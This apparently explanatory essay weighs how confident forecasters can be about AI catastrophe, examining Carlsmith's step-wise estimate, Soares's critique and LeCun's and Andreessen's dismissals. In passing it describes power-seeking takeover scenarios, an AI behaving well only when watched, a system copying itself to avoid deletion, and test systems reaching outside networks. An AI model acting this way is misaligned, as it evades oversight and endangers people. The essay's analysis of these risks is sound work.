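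Short tests also favour people who expect things to continue as they are. In the existential-risk tournament, predicting no change did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. That strategy would do equally well every year until the first catastrophe. Tetlock could test his experts, whose accuracy fell to about chance within five years, on many separate countries. With AI there may be only one transition to forecast, and if it ended in extinction, nobody could score the forecasts afterwards.

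Suppose one forecaster thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year, and another thinks it is 0.1%. Over the 74 years to 2100, the first expects a catastrophe with a probability of 78% and the second with a probability of 7%. But the first also gives a 90% chance to five years without a catastrophe, and the second gives 99.5%. After five such years, a listener who initially thought each forecaster equally likely to be right should favour the second by 52% to 48%. It would take about 120 years without a catastrophe to make the odds ten to one. To settle their disagreement sooner, the forecasters would need to name earlier events that only one of them expects.

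## Certainty that AI will be catastrophic and certainty that it will be safe

Nobody can wait 120 years to learn which forecasts about AI catastrophe were right, so anyone who is already certain must be relying on arguments. The most certain people on both sides have published theirs.

### The most confident claims

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that if anyone uses anything like current methods to build an artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, everyone on Earth will die. They write that they "do not mean that as hyperbole". Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares is its president. They think governments can still stop anyone from building such a system, so their claim is conditional and not a prediction that everyone will die.

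They are also a little less certain than their title. On the book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A miracle cure is possible, but nobody would mention it at that moment. They call the chance of death without international action "very high" but give no number. According to Astral Codex Ten's review, MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to a blunt one. The title's certainty is therefore partly a choice about how to persuade people, though the review says the authors sincerely believe their case.

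Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known scientist on the other side. In June 2023 he called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. A year later, he told a journalist that the idea of AI becoming smart enough to threaten humanity was "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot. Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated* also reports his remark that we need a system smarter than a house cat before we worry about superintelligence. By May 2026 he was calling the warnings "extremely destructive". He told Fortune (2026) that some high school students had become depressed after reading that AI would cause human extinction.

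In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because AI is code that people build and control. He wrote that AI isn't alive and will no more come to life than a toaster will. In a manifesto on technology that October, he described deaths that AI could have prevented if it had not been delayed as "a form of murder".

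### Less certain positions

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They class a catastrophe from misaligned AI as a speculative risk, meaning that researchers don't yet know whether the true risk is above zero, and they recommend policies that would help whether or not it is.

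AI companies also rate the risks of their own products. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model's abilities and dangers, Anthropic rates the model's misalignment risk as "low". One reader may take "low" to mean one in ten and another one in a million. The rating also covers only one existing model, so someone could accept it and still agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligence.

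*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The study asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds in late 2025. If organisations and governments took no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. With practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 were above 5%.

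"Catastrophe" here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single hurricane can cause losses that large, so an expert could give a high estimate without expecting AI to kill anyone. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They also concede that the standards for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

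We can't combine the 24 answers into one overall probability without knowing how much the risks overlap. If 18 risks had a 10% chance each, six had 5%, and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 89%. But some risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon would belong under at least two of them. If the other catastrophes could happen only as part of the one experts thought most likely, the chance of at least one would be only 21.5%, which is also compatible with the experts' answers.

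### Required steps and separate routes

Arguments about AI risk often have several parts, and people can get very different answers from the same parts by fitting them together differently.

Suppose a catastrophe requires six independent events, each with an 80% chance. The chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or 26%. Now suppose a catastrophe could happen by any of six independent routes, each with a 10% chance. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Someone who reasons the second way will therefore be more worried, even though they consider each route unlikely.

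Both results change if the steps or the routes share a cause. Suppose powerful AI has a 50% chance of being hard to control, and each required step has a 95% chance of happening if it is hard and a 65% chance if it is easy. Each step is still 80% likely overall, but the chance of all six rises to 41%. Once five steps have happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the sixth has a 91% chance. Similarly, suppose each separate route has a 19% chance if AI is hard to control and a 1% chance if it is easy, which makes each route 10% likely overall.

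| How the parts are related | Six required steps, 80% each | Six separate routes, 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 26% | 47% |
| Partly share a cause | 41% | 39% |
| All happen or none do | 80% | 10% |

The structure matters just as much to someone arguing that AI will be safe. Suppose six independent safeguards each have an 80% chance of working. If any one is enough to prevent a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 0.2⁶, or about 0.006%. If all six have to work, it is about 74%. Two people who agree on how reliable each safeguard is can therefore expect opposite outcomes if they disagree about how many have to work.

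### Carlsmith's estimate

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He estimated the chance of each step, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. Soares later published comments on the report and gave his own quick estimates for the same steps.

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
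|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best people at important tasks | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 90% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do great damage (over $1 trillion, say) | 65% | 95% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% |
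| This destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Soares's total is more than 13 times Carlsmith's. The third and fifth steps, which concern how hard it is to build safe AI and whether people could stop unsafe AI in time, account for a factor of more than five. The other four steps account for a factor of about 2.5.

Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. An estimate that doubles in about a year can't justify much confidence in the exact figure, though the change doesn't make either number unreasonable. The Alignment Newsletter reports that its author, Rohin, chose his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he would later have raised to about 4%. The two men's estimates are close, but both rely on Carlsmith's six steps, so if those steps divide the problem badly, both are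 wrong for the same reason.

### The objection to multiplying steps

Yudkowsky has long argued that this method pushes estimates down, a mistake he named the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares applies the objection to the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. People who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities. If they give every step about 50%, a six-step argument comes out at 1.6% and a three-step argument at 12.5%, whatever the subject. Soares worries that Carlsmith's 5% mostly reflects this habit.

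He thinks people also don't raise their estimates enough as they move down the list. If the first few surprising steps have happened, whoever predicted them was probably right about something important, and the later steps become more likely. In the example above, the sixth step had a 91% chance once the other five had happened.

Soares then applies the same method to survival instead of catastrophe. Suppose that humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, making AI safe is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and work on it competently. Someone might cautiously give these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%, and conclude that the chance of survival is 22.5%. Soares uses these numbers, which aren't his own estimates, to show that modest doubt about each step can make either outcome look unlikely, depending on which one is assumed to require all the steps.

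Carlsmith answers, in replies printed with the comments, that some claims do need several things to be true. To estimate the chance that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark eats you, for example, you should multiply probabilities. He thinks the case for an AI catastrophe needs at least three separate claims: that powerful AI arrives, that making it safe is hard, and that people fail to do so. He doubts that routes to catastrophe missing from his list would account for more than half of the risk.

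He also points out that people might survive without all three of Soares's conditions, because moderately competent researchers could solve an easy version of the problem. If the conditions have a 22.5% chance of holding and guarantee survival, a 40% chance of surviving without them raises the overall chance of survival from 22.5% to about 54%.

The objection doesn't rule out every small product. Each of Carlsmith's percentages assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them is correct, and only their sizes are in dispute. He partly agreed with Soares about one of them, saying he was considering a higher figure for the fifth step because if AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it may also be able to take over.

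Soares's numbers depend on the method too. With a three-step version of the argument, his estimate came to 77% instead of 69%. He said both were probably too low.

### Arguments that share a premise

Several arguments for the same conclusion deserve more confidence than one if they could fail separately. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers a long list of hopeful suggestions, including the idea that superintelligent AI might find humans fascinating. *Are you just pessimistic?* says that the answers "all echo each other anyway". Nearly all of them depend on the assumptions that developers have little control over what an AI system will aim for and that most possible aims leave no room for people. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, we tend to die as a side effect.

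One good argument can answer fifty objections, so repeating it is not a weakness. But because all fifty answers rely on the same argument, reading them should leave a reader no more confident in its conclusion than the main premise justifies.

LeCun has given four reasons not to worry about AI. He argues that human-level AI is still far away, and that machines won't want to dominate people because that desire is part of human nature. He also expects that engineers will make AI safe by improving it, as they have with other machines, and that nobody will build a system that turns out to be dangerous. If each reason independently had a 60% chance of being enough to keep us safe, the chance that at least one was enough would be 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%.

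But the last three reasons all assume that people will notice a dangerous tendency while they can still correct it. A machine might acquire harmful aims by accident, and engineers can't fix a fault or cancel a project over a danger they haven't noticed. If those three reasons are either all right or all wrong, the chance of catastrophe rises from about 3% to 16%. The first reason is independent of the others, but it concerns only when human-level AI will arrive.

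### Evidence that looks stronger than it is

Supporters of both views offer evidence that is more striking than it is reliable.

The book's website cites a 2023 letter about the risk of extinction, signed by hundreds of leading AI figures. The signatories said only that the risk deserved to be a global priority, so someone who thought the chance was 2% could have signed. Praise for the book doesn't always mean agreement with it, either. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, recommends it on the website but says he is sceptical that AI is on course to cause extinction. The survey in Taylor's headline, in which almost half of the CEOs thought AI could destroy humanity within ten years, shows that the worry is common. It is little evidence that the worry is correct, because running a large company doesn't give anyone special knowledge of superintelligence.

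Mathematical results can also seem more decisive than they are, even when the proofs are valid. Some researchers have proved theorems about when an ideal decision-maker would seek power, and others cite these as grounds for expecting AI to seek it. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that the leading theorems don't justify that expectation. One well-known result concerns the best possible strategies across a wide range of goals, but developers don't pick goals at random, and the systems they train don't follow perfect strategies.

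The evidence for safety is that people have used AI for decades and it has never come close to killing everyone. This evidence seems strong because there is so much of it, but almost all of it concerns systems that were less capable than people in most respects and that people could switch off. It doesn't show that more capable systems, or ones people can't switch off, would be safe. LeCun's comparison with a house cat has a similar weakness. Cats are better than many AI systems at moving around a cluttered room, but a system clumsier than a cat could still do serious damage if it was very good at breaking into computers.

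### Analogies and detailed stories

Much of the public argument consists of analogies, and most of them assume an answer to the question in dispute. One compares building a superintelligence to a friend raising a vial of poison to his lips. We know that poison kills because it has killed many people, but nobody has ever built a superintelligence. The analogy shows how sure the writers are without giving readers a reason to share their confidence.

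The book gives more of an argument for its comparison with space probes. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler explains that engineers can only approximate Martian conditions on Earth, so they don't know whether a lander will work until it arrives. The Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed for this reason. Developers will likewise have to test AI before it is powerful enough to take over, and they can't be sure it will behave the same way afterwards. The comparison makes the worry clear, but engineers survived the loss of the lander and later landed others, while the book's claim that everyone dies depends on there being no second attempt.

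In June 2023, LeCun compared asking how to make human-level AI safe with asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built a turbojet yet, and jets later became extremely reliable. But that took many attempts and happened partly because engineers studied the crashes, so the comparison is reassuring only if people would survive AI accidents and could study them. Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster doesn't answer Carlsmith's argument, which requires only a machine that makes and carries out plans, not one that is alive. A chess program is no more alive than a toaster, but it reliably makes moves that lead to checkmate.

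Some people argue that we should fear AI because chimpanzees' survival now depends on humans, who are more intelligent. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but "far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. People also have some control over how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees had none over how humans evolved.

Detail persuades in the same way as analogy. In his comments, Soares describes tiny machines that spread silently into everyone's blood and then kill everyone at once. A story this specific is very unlikely to come true, and someone who shows that such machines can't work has ruled out only one way for AI to win. But the examples still matter to the argument. Carlsmith replied that without nanotechnology, biological weapons and unlimited hacking, stories of AI taking over "get harder to tell". If the few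 available routes all depend on one doubtful technology, the conclusion does too. Soares thought that these three abilities and others were easily enough to support the argument.

### Predicting the end but not the path

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they don't need to know how AI would win to predict that it would. We know that an ice cube in hot water will melt, though we can't trace its molecules. We can be confident that a strong chess program will beat a beginner, even if we can't predict its moves.

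They are right that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path, but in each of these examples there is a specific reason for confidence. Ice has always melted in hot water, and physics explains why almost every path ends the same way. Chess players have ratings based on many games, and under the usual formula, a player rated 800 points higher has an expected score of 99%. We have no record of contests between people and superintelligent AI, so confidence about the outcome has to be justified by a mechanism that leads to the same end by almost any path.

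Yudkowsky and Soares compare predicting a good future for humans to predicting that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Anyone can invent hundreds of stories in which the whale prediction comes true, but the outcome is so specific that it won't occur unless something powerful is aiming at it. They think a good future for humans is just as specific from a superintelligence's point of view, and that current methods give developers very little ability to aim at it.

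A good future could be a tiny fraction of what is possible and still be likely, if training is effective enough. Most possible arrangements of coloured dots are meaningless, but image generators mostly produce recognisable pictures because their developers trained them to. Counting outcomes therefore isn't enough to support a prediction of catastrophe. The prediction rests on the engineering claim that developers can't train AI well enough to get a good outcome.

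Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view can answer that early image generators were terrible. Developers improved them by trial and error, and nobody died when a picture came out wrong. LeCun is also confident about an endpoint, since he expects engineers to make AI safe but can't say how. Both predictions depend on whether developers will have failures they can learn from before one that nobody survives.

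Soares and Carlsmith disagree about whether the world will get a warning before an AI catastrophe and act on it. Soares thinks AI will pass quickly from being too weak to do a trillion dollars of damage to being able to kill everyone, so there may be no useful warning. Even if there is one, he expects governments not to act on it. He predicted that they wouldn't even ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous after Covid-19, a warning about pandemics that cost ten trillion dollars. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but he pointed to the strong public reaction to the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He can imagine an AI system killing 50 million people before anyone stops it, and governments then banning the research. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough to prompt a ban, but thought it unlikely to happen.

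### What would lower their confidence

A claim about a single future event can be reasonable even though nobody can test it directly, but whoever makes it should be able to name something that would make it less likely. Soares did so in his exchange with Carlsmith, where he said he would give humanity much better odds if AI with general human abilities arrived after 2070. Some people sympathetic to his concerns would become more optimistic after a much shorter delay. One reader of *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, thought that three years of working with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about three times less likely, which would turn a 75% chance into 25%. According to another comment in the discussion, nobody can be very confident when modelling this period.

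LeCun argues from the weakness of present systems, so stronger systems should lower his confidence. But he doesn't specify a test for his comparison with a cat, and AI systems can already do things a cat can't, such as perform well in mathematics competitions. Andreessen demanded a testable hypothesis from people who fear AI and asked what would prove them wrong, but no behaviour could disprove his own claim that AI can't have goals because it isn't alive. On his account, a system that copied itself to avoid deletion would still be only code that people control.

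Narayanan and Kapoor's claims are easier to check. They predict, for example, that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections and other political events. Forecasting tournaments can test that within a few years, though a wrong prediction would count against only part of their view.

Safety tests should also be able to raise or lower people's estimates of the danger. Suppose a regulator thinks there is an even chance that a system has dangerous aims, and that systems with dangerous aims misbehave in 60% of tests while harmless ones misbehave in 20%. If the system misbehaves in a test, she should raise her estimate to 75%, and if it doesn't, she should lower it to 33%. Someone who treats every failed test as a warning must treat a passed test as at least slightly reassuring.

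Yudkowsky and Soares could object that a dangerous AI system might be clever enough to behave well whenever anyone is watching. If it misbehaves in tests only as often as a harmless system does, neither a pass nor a failure helps the regulator tell the two apart. Likewise, people who find passed tests reassuring should become less confident when a system fails one. In 2026, AI systems under test reached real networks outside their test environments, so anyone who had relied on assurances of containment should now rely on them less.

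### Charges of overconfidence and the answers

Critics have accused both sides of overconfidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes the book for offering vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. Its three authors founded a company that aims to automate work, so they have a financial interest in rejecting the book's conclusion. That is a reason to check their argument, but it doesn't refute it. A review in Lawfare makes a similar criticism, without the charge of storytelling. It accepts several reasons for thinking that superintelligence is possible, but finds the book too confident about what would follow, because those questions remain unsettled.

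On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge that they are simply gloomy. They write that they are more optimistic than most people about nuclear power, genetic engineering and many other technologies, and less worried than most about nuclear war. If so, a general tendency to expect disaster can't explain their view of AI. Their view could still be wrong, because people who judge most subjects well can misjudge one.

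Critics accuse people who are certain that AI will be safe of treating ignorance as a reason to feel safe. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander used the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that nobody can predict what AI will do, so it will be fine. *Overconfident Pessimism* similarly criticizes scientists who say that a technology is very hard to predict and then insist that it is many decades away. If they know so little, they should widen their range of dates in both directions. This criticism concerns when AI will arrive, so it applies to LeCun's claim that human-level AI is distant but not to his claim that it will be safe.

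People who expect AI to be safe can reply that anyone predicting something unprecedented has to provide the evidence. Andreessen likened people who fear AI to doomsday cults, and every past prediction of the end of the world has failed. That base rate is a good reason to start with a low probability. But nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction, so the record would look just as reassuring if the past had been more dangerous than we think. Most of those predictions also included no argument about how a particular machine would work.

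LeCun has also questioned the motives behind the warnings, telling Fortune not to listen to CEOs because they have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. He may be right about some CEOs, but that doesn't explain the warnings from Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence.

### What doubts about a speaker can show

Suppose a psychologist could prove that Yudkowsky feels certain only because his story is so coherent. His certainty would then be no evidence that the story is true, because he would feel just as certain if it were false. A listener who had raised her estimate because he sounded certain should return it to its earlier level, but no lower, since people can believe true things for bad reasons. The same applies to LeCun, and to any listener who discovers that she trusted one of them mostly because his account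 was easy to follow.

The disagreement shows that certainty is a poor guide here. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI risk. Suppose a hundred equally qualified people split evenly, and each is 95% sure of their own side. Half of them will be wrong, so as a group they are overconfident by 45 percentage points. But one half may have understood something that the other missed, and a listener can find out only by examining the arguments.

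A listener who thought the chance of catastrophe was 5% before she heard two equally uninformative speakers should still think it is 5%. Distrusting both sides is not a reason to move to 50%. If she divides the future into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" and gives each half, she could just as easily have divided it into catastrophe, slow change and great prosperity, and given each a third. Averaging the speakers' estimates doesn't help much either, because the result depends on the method. If one says 95% and the other says 0.1%, the ordinary average is 48%, but multiplying their odds and taking the square root, another common method, gives 12%.

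Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the middle figure. They say that counting hopeful and gloomy stories and settling somewhere in between means ignoring the arguments on both sides. But they add that even a fifty-fifty chance of catastrophe would be far more than enough to justify an aggressive international response. If they are right about that, a government doesn't have to share their certainty to support a ban, so opponents have to do more than show that the certainty is unjustified.
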